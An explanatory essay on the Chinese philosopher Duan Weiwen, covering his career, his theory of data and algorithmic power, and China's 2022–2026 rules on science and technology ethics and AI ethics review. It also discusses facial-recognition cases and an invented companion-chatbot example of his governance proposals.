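# Duan Weiwen on AI ethics and the governance of technology in China

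## Who is Duan Weiwen, and what is his place in China's technology ethics policy?

Duan Weiwen (段伟文) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the state's research academy for philosophy and the social sciences. Since the early 2000s he has written on ethics, first of cyberspace, then of data and algorithms, and now of artificial intelligence. Chinese officials and academics group these subjects under science and technology ethics (科技伦理), their term for the ethical norms covering research and technology, from gene editing to AI.

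The Chinese leadership's 2022 policy document on technology ethics defines the term as the values and rules of conduct that research and technology development must follow, but people also use it more broadly. In *科技伦理研究的身份困境分析*, Wang Shuo complains that the core concept has grown vaguer as talk of ethics has spread. He argues that it now extends beyond both research ethics and the ethics of technology to the social ethics of a whole "age of science and technology". Duan's work fits this broader meaning.

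### Career and books

Duan has a bachelor's degree in physics from Central China Normal University and a master's and a doctorate in the philosophy of science and technology from Renmin University of China, according to *Weiwen Duan*, a Berggruen Institute profile from his 2020–21 fellowship there. He was a visiting scholar at Oxford, the Colorado School of Mines and the University of Pittsburgh. At the time of the fellowship, he headed the department of philosophy of science and technology in CASS's Institute of Philosophy and directed the academy's research centre for science, technology and society. He also sat on the editorial boards of two English-language journals, one on information and ethics and one on responsible innovation.

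The first of Duan's four main books, *Truss up Time* (2001), whose Chinese title is closer to "time in bonds", is about how technology affects the world of everyday life. *Ethical Reflection on Cyberspace* (2002) examines what happens to ethics online. *Acceptable Science* (2014) covers the foundations of contemporary science and the conditions under which people can accept it. *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization* (2020) discusses the ethical basis that a civilization running on information needs.

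His posts have probably changed since the fellowship. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a Fudan University report by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), lists him as a research fellow at two other CASS units, the Cultural Development Promotion Center and the AI Research Promotion Center. It mentions neither the Institute of Philosophy nor a directorship. The Chinese edition, from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, gives the same two affiliations, so the difference is not a translation error. A short biography can omit posts, so it is safest to say only that Duan remains at CASS and that he held the headships in 2020–21.

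CASS was founded in 1977 and answers directly to the State Council, China's cabinet. It cannot make rules, but it has close ties to the people who do. Wang Weiguang, who became its president in 2013, was also a member of the Communist Party's Central Committee and a former vice-president of the Party's school for officials, according to the World Economic Forum's *Wang Weiguang*. Scholars without such positions take part in policymaking by writing internal reports for officials, doing studies that ministries commission, commenting on drafts, and explaining policy in the press. The academy also holds seminars, including one on academic ethics in the age of AI on 8 November 2026, which the Economic Daily's *“人工智能时代的学术伦理”研讨会举办* (2026) covers.

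A CASS scholar's influence on any particular rule is hard to show from outside because internal reports rarely become public. Duan's positions and public statements can be established, but his published biographies do not show whether any sentence in a Chinese regulation goes back to him.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

On 20 March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued the Opinions on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance. In Chinese administration, "opinions" are instructions from the central leadership to ministries and provinces. They carry authority but are not a statute with penalties. The 2022 Opinions set out five principles: promote human well-being, respect the right to life, be fair, keep risks within reason, and be open. They also called for ethics to come first and for governance to be "agile", and they put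 a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee in charge of guiding and coordinating the whole system.

Duan's discipline responded quickly. Its learned society in China is named for the "dialectics of nature", a phrase from Engels. An editor's note printed with Wang and Gao (2022), in *科技异化新态势下伦理治理的新精神*, lists four meetings on ethics governance and ethics teaching that the society's branches held between the end of March and early September 2022.

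The Measures for the Ethics Review of Science and Technology (Trial), in force since December 2023, turned the principles into a procedure. In an ethics review, a committee examines a project before and during the work. An institution active in the life sciences, medicine or AI must have such a committee if its research touches ethically sensitive areas; others may set one up if they need it. For the riskiest projects, a second group of experts must then re-examine the case. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes this combination of self-review by institutions and expert review for high-risk cases as the core of the arrangement.

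The high-risk list includes three kinds of AI work: developing systems that fuse human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; developing algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness; and work on highly autonomous decision systems for settings that pose safety or health risks.

The next rules covered only AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*, consultation on a draft began in August 2025, and the ministry and other agencies issued the final trial measures on 20 March 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the release on 3 April and said ten departments had issued the measures jointly. The measures took effect on the day of issue and keep the high-risk categories from 2023. Zhu (2026),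 in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, lists human-machine fusion systems first among these categories.

The draft and final text differ on which institutions should set up an AI ethics committee. The Xinmin Evening News's *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025) quotes the draft as saying that institutions with the means to do so should set one up. Article 9 of the final version, which the newsletter *清风物语* (2026) reprints in full in Chinese, drops the condition about means and refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 measures. The duty now depends on what an institution works on, not on its means. It is still not universal, although Geopolitechs writes that all universities, research institutions and companies engaged in AI development must have a committee.

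An institution that has no committee, or whose committee is not capable of doing the review, hands the review to a "service centre". Local authorities and ministries set up these centres within existing organisations. A developer with no employer also has to use one. A centre may not both review and re-examine the same project.

A committee must include people with backgrounds in AI technology, its application, ethics and law, and at least five members have to attend a review meeting. They examine a project under six heads:

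- **Well-being:** whether the work has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** how the developers chose their training data, and what they do against discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", a phrase that brings to mind delivery riders and drivers whose pace a platform's software sets.
- **Control:** whether the system holds up in extreme situations, and whether users can intervene in its operation.
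- **Transparency:** whether the developers disclose its purpose, logic and risks.
- **Traceability:** whether logs record each stage well enough to assign responsibility, and whether the staff have the right qualifications.
- **Privacy:** whether personal data have sufficient protection from collection to use.

The draft had five headings, including one for staff qualifications. The later version adds well-being and privacy and reduces staff qualifications to a clause.

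Under the measures, the committee has 30 days to approve a project, return it for changes and a second review, or refuse it. It then checks approved work, generally at least once a year, or every six months for projects on the high-risk list, and can suspend or stop the work if the risks change. The measures contain no penalties of their own and refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress.

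Article 26 considerably weakens the expert stage. Some AI products already need registration, filing or a licence under China's rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI. Where that process requires compliance with ethics, the developer can skip the expert re-examination. Those rules cover public chatbots and recommendation feeds, which are also the kinds of system that might sway opinion, so expert re-examination may be rarer than the high-risk list suggests.

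Outside readers have stressed the political side of the reviews. In the introduction to its translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says the reviews are meant to confirm that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the Party-led social order. The final text lists "public order" as one of five areas of risk, along with human dignity, life and health, the environment and sustainable development. CSET's wording is an interpretation, but the high-risk entry on public opinion gives it some support.

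In late 2026 the measures are in force but still being piloted. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the ministry would start the pilot in provincial-level regions that host national pilot zones for AI. Jiang (2026), in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, reports that on 26 August the ministry was organising review and service work in several cities. Liu (2026), in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, describes the founding of a new national body for scholars, the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, at Fudan on 27–28 November, with the computer scientist Mei Hong of Peking University as its first president. At the meeting Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of CASS, said that the field has consensus but lacks action, that it has principles but no concrete measures to judge by, and that technology changes faster than the rules.

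### Duan's advisory role

Duan's best-documented tie to the state is a research grant. The Berggruen Institute lists him as chief expert of a major National Social Science Fund project that ran from 2017 to 2022. The project studied the "intelligence revolution" and the prospect of humanity's deep technologization (深度科技化), Duan's term for the growing penetration of human life, bodies and thought by science and technology. The grant shows that the state thought the subject worth funding and Duan suitable to lead the work. But it was for philosophical research, and a grant of this kind gives its holder no part in drafting rules.

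The same profile lists him as one of the deputy chairmen of the Committee of Big Data Experts of China, but does not state which body the committee answers to or what it decides. The title is therefore evidence of standing among specialists rather than of official authority. A private institute awarded the fellowship, during which Duan planned to lead the drafting of a report on the ethics of facial recognition.

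Duan was most recently listed as an adviser to a 2026 report by Yang and colleagues on the risks of AI that far exceeds human ability, written for a forum at the World AI Conference. The report prints his biography among those of eleven advisers. He is not one of the twelve members of the writing team, so the report's argument is that of Yang and his co-authors and shouldn't be quoted as Duan's view.

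Some other entries on that list include formal roles in technology governance. Cao Jianfeng, a legal scholar at Shenzhen University, is listed as a member of Shenzhen's expert advisory committee on science and technology ethics. Fan Kefeng is vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which works on technical standards. Duan's entry gives only his two research posts and his fields of study.

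The clearest comparison at the national level is Wang Guoyu, a professor on the medical ethics subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. The subcommittee drew up guidelines for research on AI in medical imaging, which the science ministry published on 27 August 2026. Liu (2026), in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, quotes Wang explaining them, but we cannot tell from her membership alone which passages, if any, she wrote.

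Neither the 2020–21 profile nor the 2026 biography lists Duan as a member of the national committee, one of its subcommittees or a ministry's ethics body. This is only weak evidence that he has never served on one, since both texts are short and may leave it out. Based on public information, he is a senior state-employed scholar who has led a state-funded project and whom others ask for advice, and he comments on Chinese rules as an expert speaking for himself.

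## How does Duan think data and algorithms give power over people?

Duan's account of data power is older than the AI systems he now applies it to. In a 2008 essay, *超越“知识—权力”结构的信息伦理反思* ("reflections on information ethics beyond the knowledge–power structure"), he argues that people who can know others through information also gain power over them. He was writing about websites, online games and mobile networks. His later work keeps this argument and adds the technical steps that turn records of people's behaviour into decisions about their lives.

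### Information space and the knowledge–power structure

Duan uses "information space" to mean the space-like settings that digital networks create, such as cyberspace. He describes three dimensions of it, mostly using concepts from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger.

One way is through objectification (对象性). Engineers extract information from everything they can register and make it computable, so that someone can process events in advance and control them in real time. Heidegger complained that modern technology presents everything, including people, as stock waiting for use. Duan thinks this now applies to knowledge too, which becomes a resource that people other than its creators can trade and exploit.

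Intentionality (意向性), the philosophical term for the mind being directed at something, covers how users look for information that suits their interests and put out information for others to find. The last dimension is intersubjectivity (交互性): users share the space and its meanings. But they do not set the terms on which they interact. Duan writes of a "worldmaking power" that reshapes both what people attend to and how they relate to each other.

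Duan begins his explanation of this power with Auguste Comte's formula that knowledge serves foresight and foresight serves power. He then turns to Michel Foucault, who saw modern knowledge as a means of discipline and took as his model the panopticon, a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. In Duan's version, everybody observes and can be observed, but not equally. The interested parties he lists include users, content providers, hardware makers, regulators and the state, and those with the most knowledge and power dominate the rest.

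Two feedback loops keep them there. In the "technology spiral", each advance in information technology creates demand for more of it, which strengthens the suppliers. In the "market spiral", a network becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. Duan cites Metcalfe's law, under which the total value of a network with *n* users grows roughly as *n*², because each user can reach *n* − 1 others. A network with ten times as many users is therefore about a hundred times as valuable, and the disadvantage of staying out grows with each person who joins.

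Duan argues that ordinary users don't hold the power, even though their presence creates the value, because the market spiral operates on top of the technology spiral, where the suppliers lead. Metcalfe's law is only a rule of thumb and probably exaggerates the value of large networks, since most of their users never contact each other. His argument still holds under a weaker version of the law, because it requires only that leaving becomes harder as a network grows.

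Duan also describes a less direct form of control. He argues that the information industry works on people's desires, turns the attention of many into wealth for a few, and leaves users too absorbed to ask whether the power over them is legitimate. He blames this for addiction, fragmented identities and a weakened sense of time and reality. These are philosophical diagnoses, and the essay gives no data on how common the harms are.

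His remarks on "information barriers" are more concrete, though he names no country. He grants that filtering and panoptic surveillance can help keep information secure, but says they may also block neutral information and new ways of producing knowledge. He adds that they generally don't block corrosive entertainment, because too many interests depend on it, and that consumers end up paying for the barriers.

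### Rights, communities and the self

Duan's alternative begins with information rights, including rights to access and publish information, to privacy, to security and to intellectual property. At a minimum these are negative rights, which oblige others not to interfere. He goes further by analogy with environmental justice, arguing that people need access to information because they can no longer live outside the information environment, so basic information rights should count as human rights. He thinks some should also become positive rights, which oblige someone to provide what the right covers. Duan also holds people responsible for what they do online, and would judge their actions by their near and distant effects, both online and in the physical world.

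Duan proposes that online communities govern themselves. Members start from a rough consensus and set rules. When they run into a conflict the rules don't cover, they negotiate and adopt new ones. He adds that this works only if a community has some mechanism for deliberation and ethical guidance.

Individuals need an ethics as well, because people spend much of their online life alone with a screen. Duan borrows from Foucault the idea of working on oneself through reflection and self-management, and adds two tests. A person's fulfilment must not obstruct the legitimate fulfilment of others, and their present enjoyment must not reduce their capacity for later development and happiness. The second test works fairly well for compulsive games. But this approach relies heavily on users, who are the weakest party, and self-management gives them little protection if designers target their weaknesses,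 as Duan says they do.

Duan partly makes up for this with what the sociologist Anthony Giddens calls life politics, which is about how people should live. Power from below is supposed to check the power of hierarchies. Duan sees signs of it in online consumer campaigns, public comment, the disclosure of information and academic criticism. But he rejects the early internet activist John Perry Barlow's prediction that cyberspace would become independent of the physical world.

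### From traces to predictions

In 2018 Duan published an article on algorithmic power, the ability to sort, predict and steer people through automated processing of data about them. Its title translates as "The Algorithmic Power of Data Intelligence and its Boundary Correction". Sun and Xiao (2024), in *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law*, count more than 50 Chinese articles on algorithmic power from 2018 onwards. They cite Duan's as one of the few to approach the topic through the philosophy of the subject and the protection of rights. The legal articles mostly deal with opaque algorithms, discrimination, privacy and fair procedure.

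Duan explained how data give power over people in a talk at a June forum in Hangzhou, apparently in 2021. According to the summary in the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*, he spoke of people "under the gaze of data". He said digital traces let others measure people's behaviour, which makes them objects of knowledge in Foucault's sense. But few have the right to do the measuring, and most people have little idea where the data come from or how they are used.

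Next, the platform makes inferences about a person, which it can do without understanding them well. Duan compares this method to the "as if" philosophy of Hans Vaihinger, who held that people form ideas of the world to get around in it, not to copy it. In Duan's example, if more men than women watch Argentinian football matches, a system will probably label a viewer male, whatever the viewer's actual gender. If 70 of every 100 viewers are men, the label is wrong for the other 30, but an advertiser may still find it worth paying for. The error matters little to the company but may matter a good deal to the person, particularly if a lender or employer uses the same method to decide on a loan or a job.

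Duan points out that people worry about their calls and chats being exposed, but most analysis does not require their content. It uses metadata, such as when a call was made, from where, and how long it lasted. Duan compares data to a second skin, and calls the unfavourable or suspicious traces that a person cannot remove "data scars".

Prediction then leads to intervention, because people who expect an unknown risk act in advance to control it. A firm or agency with enough data can intervene in many people's lives at once. Duan calls the extreme case "possibility management", which means deciding people's present and future opportunities from earlier data about them. He sees this as a move from Foucault's disciplinary society to what Gilles Deleuze called the society of control. A disciplinary society trains people to conform through institutions such as schools and prisons, while a society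 of control adjusts the options available to them, often without their noticing.

The central objection in *Ethical Calibration for an Intelligent Analysis Society* (Duan 2022) is that intelligent surveillance is "speculative cognition", guesswork about people from their behaviour, which can misread them and interfere improperly with their agency. This argument is stronger than a general dislike of being watched because it applies even where people have consented to the data collection. But it is incomplete, since more accurate models would solve the problem if error were all that was wrong. The 2008 essay fills this gap by locating the harm in unequal power, which accurate predictions increase.

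Duan would restrict the abuse of data rather than stop its collection. In the Hangzhou talk, he said that technology-assisted governance might deal with many social problems more efficiently, but he warned against "machine bureaucracies" and the belief that technology alone can solve such problems. He argued that if a society of data and AI surveillance is certain to come, it needs a new social contract to balance progress against risk. In his 2022 paper, he calls for boundaries on abuse and an "ethical reflection arc" to restrict and correct it, a term presumably modeled on the reflex arc in physiology. *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (Duan 2025) proposes, among other measures, ethical and legal thresholds and the principle of proportionality, under which a measure may intrude no further than its purpose justifies. These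 proposals do not yet specify which inferences a company must not draw.

### A face scan at the gate

During his Berggruen fellowship, Duan planned a report on facial recognition. He meant to ask what China could learn from other societies' attitudes to the technology, and to draw on China's own cultural and philosophical background. It is unclear whether he finished the report, because the Berggruen Institute profile describes only the plan and no published version is easy to find.

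Lee and Zhou (2025), in *FRT Regulation in China*, describe a "staggering level of penetration" of facial recognition, which is used in payment, hospitals and residential security as well as in state surveillance. Zhou, in *Not smiling for the camera*, reports that the managers of a building on the outskirts of Beijing announced face-scan entry during the pandemic to help with contact tracing. They asked the more than 500 residents to come in for photographs, which they would link to the residents' other personal information.

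Replacing keys with face scans in a housing compound of that size can illustrate Duan's argument, though the example is not his. The system collects a photograph of each resident, turns it into a numerical template, and links the template to a name, a flat and probably a phone number. It also records the time and place of every entry. From the times alone, the managers could tell who works night shifts, who has been away for a month, and which flat has a lodger the owner never declared. A record of the undeclared lodger might well become a data scar.

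Residents rarely have a say in these decisions. The management company chooses the system, and the supplier sets how closely a face must match its template. A stricter setting keeps out more strangers but also more residents. If 500 residents each come in twice a day and the system wrongly rejects 1 per cent of attempts, it will turn residents away ten times a day. Engineers can reduce that number, but they cannot settle whether the gate should have a camera. Sun and Xiao make this point about street surveillance, where engineers are responsible for accuracy but not for choosing which corner to watch.

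A resident who objects has had clearer rules to rely on since 1 June 2025, when China's Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued them. Anyone who uses the technology must have a specific purpose and sufficient need, choose the method that least affects people's rights, and assess that effect beforehand. If the legal basis is consent, it must be separate, voluntary and informed, and people can withdraw it. Face data must stay on the device unless the person separately agrees or the law provides otherwise. If another method would serve the same purpose, a face scan must not be the only way to verify identity, and people who refuse it must get a reasonable and convenient alternative. So the compound has to offer a card or something similar, unless the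 state has set other rules.

These requirements come close to the proportionality Duan asks for, and are much more specific. But a rule about faces leaves out other records. If a resident switches to a personal entry card, the card log still records the time and place of every entry, and someone could draw nearly all the same inferences from it about night shifts and lodgers. China's general law on personal information covers that log, and at the Hangzhou forum the legal scholar Xu Ke listed the rights it gives people against automated decisions: to know, to receive an explanation, to refuse and to have a human intervene. However, residents can use these rights only after finding out that someone has drawn an inference about them, and Duan says most people never see this happen.

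### Can an ethics of data power restrain the powerful?

The main objection to Duan is that his ethics has little force against a large platform or the state unless people have rights they can enforce. China's first lawsuit over facial recognition suggests that even enforceable rights can be weak. Lao Dongyan describes the case in *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析*. In April 2019 Guo Bing paid 1,360 yuan for a two-person annual pass to a Hangzhou safari park and registered his fingerprints. The park later switched to face scans and told customers they could not enter normally without registering their faces. Guo sued that October. According to Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*, he is an academic who never meant to become a public figure.

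The trial court awarded him 1,038 yuan, including 360 for travel, and ordered the park to delete his facial data. It rejected his other claims. Lao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, welcomes the recognition of a right to deletion, but thinks the two courts that heard the case read the law in the industry's favour. She argues that awards like this neither encourage people to sue nor deter companies.

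Collective action can do more. Duan Liqiong and Tan Jingyi (2024), in *大规模个人信息侵权中非物质性损害的要件认定及救济导向*, discuss the first civil public-interest suit over facial data, brought on behalf of the public. Individual victims of large-scale leaks seldom suffer a provable financial loss. The authors describe an approach that allows compensation for non-material harm if the harm is significant and objective and the violation caused the risk of a leak. The offender can reduce the payment through remedial work, such as using its own case to warn others.

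In *Authoritarian Privacy*, Jia (2024) asks why a government that runs a massive surveillance apparatus also enforces privacy law. The usual explanations are the digital economy, influence abroad and national security. Jia adds that the leadership gains legitimacy by appearing to protect citizens' privacy from companies and local officials. A law that serves this purpose can restrain a property manager very effectively while leaving central surveillance alone.

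Chinese legal scholars do discuss limits on government. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, argues that agencies should collect data only in proportion to their task and share it only for specific purposes, and that people should have a right to refuse automated decisions. Yang Jian, in *认真对待个人信息保护的社会结构*, argues that AI has shifted so much power to companies and government that the use of coercion lacks sufficient justification, and that both must win back public trust. Sun and Xiao also want the law to bind "digital public power" as well as private digital power.

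Duan does not answer the objection directly, but his texts contain the start of a reply. In the 2008 essay, he already counts the state among the interested parties and treats basic information rights as human rights, so he never meant ethics to replace rights. He also cites the World Bank's conditions for giving people more power over their lives, including access to information, participation and accountability. By 2025 he was asking for legal thresholds alongside ethical ones. He does not say which court or agency should enforce them, or what happens when the offender is the government. The objection therefore seriously weakens his remedies but barely affects his diagnosis, which explains why a right to delete a photograph does little about what others have already inferred from it.

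## How can ethics govern a technology that is still changing?

The rules on face scans can be specific because everyone knows what a camera at a gate does. Regulators have less to go on when a technology's makers are still finding out what it can do. Chinese scientists disagree about when to step in, according to Gao Wen, who headed the AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee in 2024. Some want strict precautions now, while others see no need to slow development yet. Gao proposes building an off switch into AI from the start, as carmakers fit brakes, the Shanghai daily 文汇报 (2024) reports. At the same forum, Matthew Liao, a bioethicist at New York University, said that regulators who act early can steer a technology but can hardly predict its later risks. Those who wait have to manage a technology that is already in use and that people and businesses often depend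 on.

Duan's answer is ethical adjustment (伦理调适), in which people revise their norms and a technology's design and use in response to each other.

### From values to revised norms

Duan used the term in the title of a 2017 article, where he paired it with the examination of values (价值审度). In 2022 he wrote of "calibration", and by 2025 he was describing ethical norms as assumptions that groups keep updating. Together these texts suggest a cycle in which people examine the values a technology affects, set provisional norms, build them into design and institutions, watch the effects, and revise. These five steps are a reconstruction, not Duan's own formula.

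In public, Duan has spoken most clearly about examining values. At the World Internet Conference in November 2022, he said that data and algorithms had caused many unprecedented value conflicts, and he called for dialogue across disciplines and cultures about the values AI should be based on (China Daily, *Quotable quotes from tech moguls at 2022 World Internet Conference*, 2022). But in his paper on calibration, he observes that society quietly came to run on data analysis before anyone had thoroughly analysed the values behind turning the world into data.

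One way to begin is to ask the public. Zhang Xueyi, Zhou Zhou and Zheng Yuhan (2025), in *公众人工智能价值敏感性的测度解析*, measured which values people are most alert to in AI. Transparency came first, followed by fair algorithms, protection of jobs and clear responsibility, while information security attracted little concern. Someone who followed only this ranking would neglect much of what Duan says about data power, which works through inferences that most people never see. Surveys are useful, but they cannot replace arguments about values that people overlook.

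Ma Jie (2026), in *科技伦理审查的适应性机制研究*, describes in detail how a committee could run the rest of the cycle. She does not present her account as Duan's theory, but it is close to his. She starts from reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls in which a person moves back and forth between judgements about particular cases and general principles, correcting either until they fit. Norman Daniels later added a third element, background theories, which for gene editing would include the science of heredity and philosophical accounts of personal identity.

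In Ma's version, a committee first sets principles from its considered judgements, existing norms and relevant theories. It then applies them and collects evidence on how the technology performs, whether it complies and whether people accept it. If principles and results diverge, the committee can revise either the principles or its assessment of the technology. It redraws the principles' limits when a technology satisfies them and still does harm, and re-examines an assessment of consequences that clashes with considered moral judgement. Ma's example is facial recognition, whose convenience and surveillance risks have forced people to redefine what privacy they can reasonably expect.

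She also shows how a single review can fail even if the committee makes no mistake, because the risk can arise afterwards. For example, a company may remove the names from a set of personal data, and the rules then free it from further duties. Someone may later work out who the people are by combining the data with other records.

Building a norm into design means turning it into features. For privacy, Ma lists collecting as little data as possible, encrypting messages end to end and giving users control. But the norm does not always come first. She points out that "algorithmic fairness" acquired its working definitions only as engineers practised machine learning.

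In *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能*, Luo Ao and Li Tao (2026) make a more ambitious proposal, that designers embed ethical principles in the behaviour of AI systems. They also want many parties to share in governing these systems. They argue that AI has moved from tool to collaborator to "quasi-subject", meaning that it shapes how people perceive, judge and act in moral matters.

Xia Yonghong (2025), in *人工智能伦理治理范式：从价值对齐到价值共生*, doubts that designers can align machines with human values in this way. Part of his case is technical. Much of what people know about decent behaviour, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift, is unwritten. He retells Daniel Dennett's story of a robot sent to fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the trolley that holds the battery, but the bomb is on it too. An improved robot is still working through irrelevant consequences, such as the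 colour of the room, when the bomb explodes. Xia submitted the article in early 2024, and this technical argument is now much less convincing because current language models usually understand what an ordinary instruction leaves unsaid.

His other argument, which has lasted better, is that people disagree about values and values change, so a designer who fixes one set in a machine may entrench whichever is dominant. That is a reason to keep embedded norms open to revision, as Duan's approach would require. *人工智能价值对齐中的元价值规范探析* (2026) treats every concrete value goal as incomplete and open to correction, but adds the useful condition that whoever wants to change one must give the fullest reasons possible.

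### Risks without a single fault

In his 2025 paper, Duan explains why the cycle has to cover more than individual products. He begins with the sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, institutions and practices that make it work. New technology changes this system, so some of the technology's ethical risks are structural. These are the deep-seated risks in the paper's title, and a committee that looks only for misuse or faults will miss them.

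The background is deep technologization, the subject of Duan's earlier state-funded project. Other scholars now use the term too, including Yao Bingyang, Wang Huihui and Chen Qingjiang (2025), who apply it to medicine in *深度科技化时代医学科技伦理治理路径探究*. Li Zhengfeng and Liu Yaoyao (2024) describe a similar change in *科技伦理治理要准确把握新科技革命及其伦理问题的新特点*, where technology that once replaced physical work now replaces mental work.

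Student essays show the difference between a misuse and a structural risk, although the example is not Duan's. A student who submits a chatbot's essay may be breaking a rule, which a teacher can deal with. But Wang Meihua (2026), in *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？*, worries about people routinely handing over the slow work of thinking, which she compares to a muscle that needs use. Leng Ming (2026), in *以科技伦理守住AI时代育人底线*, points out that universities can now learn less about a student's abilities from a finished paper or a correct program. Universities would have to change how they assess students even if every student followed the rules.

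Duan treats both risk perceptions and ethical norms as collective cognition, "provisional working assumptions" that the relevant groups continually update. A norm can be provisional and still bind people for a long time. For decades, many countries have barred scientists from growing human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Wang Shuo notes that calls to relax the limit have now made the principle of respect for life less clear.

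How a norm changes depends largely on which groups update it. Wang Shuo cites an analysis of online reactions to He Jiankui, the scientist who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. Officials and elites condemned him strongly, while part of the public thought it more important for China to be first than to follow international ethical standards. If that part of the public had updated the norm, they would probably have weakened it. Describing norms as collective cognition explains how they change, but does not show whether a change is an improvement.

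Finally, Duan argues that risk perception is systemic and can be changed, and that it shapes and enlarges the space for innovation. For example, if people see gene editing as a single danger, they may want to ban all of it. Ma describes how a World Health Organization expert committee instead recommended relatively loose regulation for therapies that alter a patient's ordinary body cells, strict limits on changes that children would inherit, and caution about enhancement. This more precise view of the risk gives researchers room to work on the therapies.

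But an industry can reshape risk perceptions too. A developer usually knows more about its product than anyone else, and it can present each relaxation of a norm as an update to match the technology. Song (2021), in *Ethical adaptation and legal regulation of modern technology*, argues that ethical adaptation has considerable influence but restrains people only weakly, so the law has to take over where it fails. Du Yanyong, who edited the group of articles in which Xia's appeared, thinks ethical governance has an advantage over law because it is flexible and agile. Both are right, since the flexibility that lets a norm keep up with a technology also makes the norm easier to weaken. Duan needs something firmer than provisional norms, and part of his five-point programme provides it.

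### Five proposals and a companion chatbot

Duan calls his proposals preemptive, which fits the official line. According to Fudan University, Xi Jinping had asked in 2021 for forward-looking assessment of the social risks and ethical challenges of new technology. Duan proposes ethical boundaries for scientific inquiry, ethical and legal thresholds, open and comprehensive governance, better public literacy in technology ethics, and respect for proportionality.

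To see what these would involve, suppose a company sells a companion chatbot with a million users. The chatbot remembers past conversations, expresses affection, and messages users who have been silent for a day. The example is invented, and Duan does not discuss it.

A boundary on inquiry could apply before the product exists. If the company wanted to test which farewell message makes lonely users stay longest, a boundary against experiments designed to deepen emotional dependence would rule out the test whatever its results. This makes boundaries harder for a company to get around than other norms, because it cannot win an exception by promising good results.

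Boundaries are in tension with the claim that ethical norms are provisional. Ma handles a similar tension by treating human dignity and basic rights as absolute limits and letting committees weigh other values case by case. Duan could adopt the same division. A ban on telling users that the chatbot is human might then be fixed, while the number of messages it may send each day could change with experience. People would still argue about which norms should be fixed, but a company could not reopen that question with every new version.

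Under Chinese ethics review, the company's own committee would judge the farewell test as a particular project and could refuse it on grounds of well-being. It is less certain that outside experts would also review it. The high-risk list covers systems that strongly affect emotions, but only if they fuse human and machine, and a lawyer could argue that a chat app does not. Even if it does, the exemption for products that already go through registration might apply.

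Thresholds apply once the product is running. For example, an ethical threshold might require the company to review its design if more than 1 per cent of users talk to the chatbot for over four hours a day, and a legal threshold might stop it from accepting new users at 3 per cent. If monitoring finds 2 per cent, or 20,000 people, the review begins. But if the company could redefine heavy use as six hours, the share might fall to 0.8 per cent and the duty to review would disappear, even though people were using the chatbot as much as before. So a threshold restrains the company only if someone else controls both the number and the definition.

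Ma wants a new round of reflection to start automatically when an important indicator crosses a preset limit. The Chinese measures rely more on scheduled checks, and a company can replace the model behind a chatbot several times between two of them. An automatic trigger would therefore add to the present system by prompting reflection between checks.

It would also matter for Gao Wen's off switch. Unlike braking a car, switching off a companion could distress the people who depend on it most. The company needs to act while few users depend on it that heavily, because if the threshold comes too late, all the remaining options will be bad.

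Duan's philosophy gives no basis for the figure of 1 per cent. This supports Wang Shuo's serious complaint that Chinese research on technology ethics consists mostly of abstract normative work, which gives little guidance to people who govern. He counts 7,103 articles on the subject in leading Chinese journals up to 2024, about three-fifths of them from the last six years. Worldwide, institutions issued more than 200 guidelines and recommendations on AI ethics between 2016 and 2022. Wang recommends surveys, case studies, analysis of online discussion, and simulations.

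A committee with 30 days to judge the chatbot would benefit from such studies, which could measure how many heavy users become lonelier and whether a reminder to take a break has any effect. The committee would still have to decide for itself how much added loneliness is acceptable in return for the comfort others receive, and Duan's proposals at least direct it to that question. But the proposals need the evidence Wang Shuo asks for to be usable, and until someone supplies it, a committee will have to guess where to set its thresholds.

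Open governance would involve people besides the company and its reviewers, such as users, parents and psychologists. Liu reports that at the new national society's first annual meeting, Jiang Xiaojuan called for the market, society and citizens to share in governance while the government takes charge of the most important prohibitions. This combination of wide participation and a few firm prohibitions is similar to Duan's approach.

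Openness also helps against ethics washing, the use of ethics as decoration. In an article, Du Yanyong and Yang Jin define it by hypocrisy in the motive and falsity in the result. Suppose the chatbot company publishes a charter on users' well-being but pays its product managers according to minutes of use. Outsiders can rarely prove a motive, but they can check results if the company has to publish them. They would want to know whether the committee ever refused a feature, and what the company did when heavy use rose. Ma proposes a traceable record of each decision, including objections and reasons, with protection for trade secrets and personal privacy.

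Because institutions in China mostly review their own work, a committee that exists only for show can approve a harmful feature with all the paperwork in order, though a conscientious one can stop it. Duan's legal threshold therefore protects against ethics washing better than another statement of principles would.

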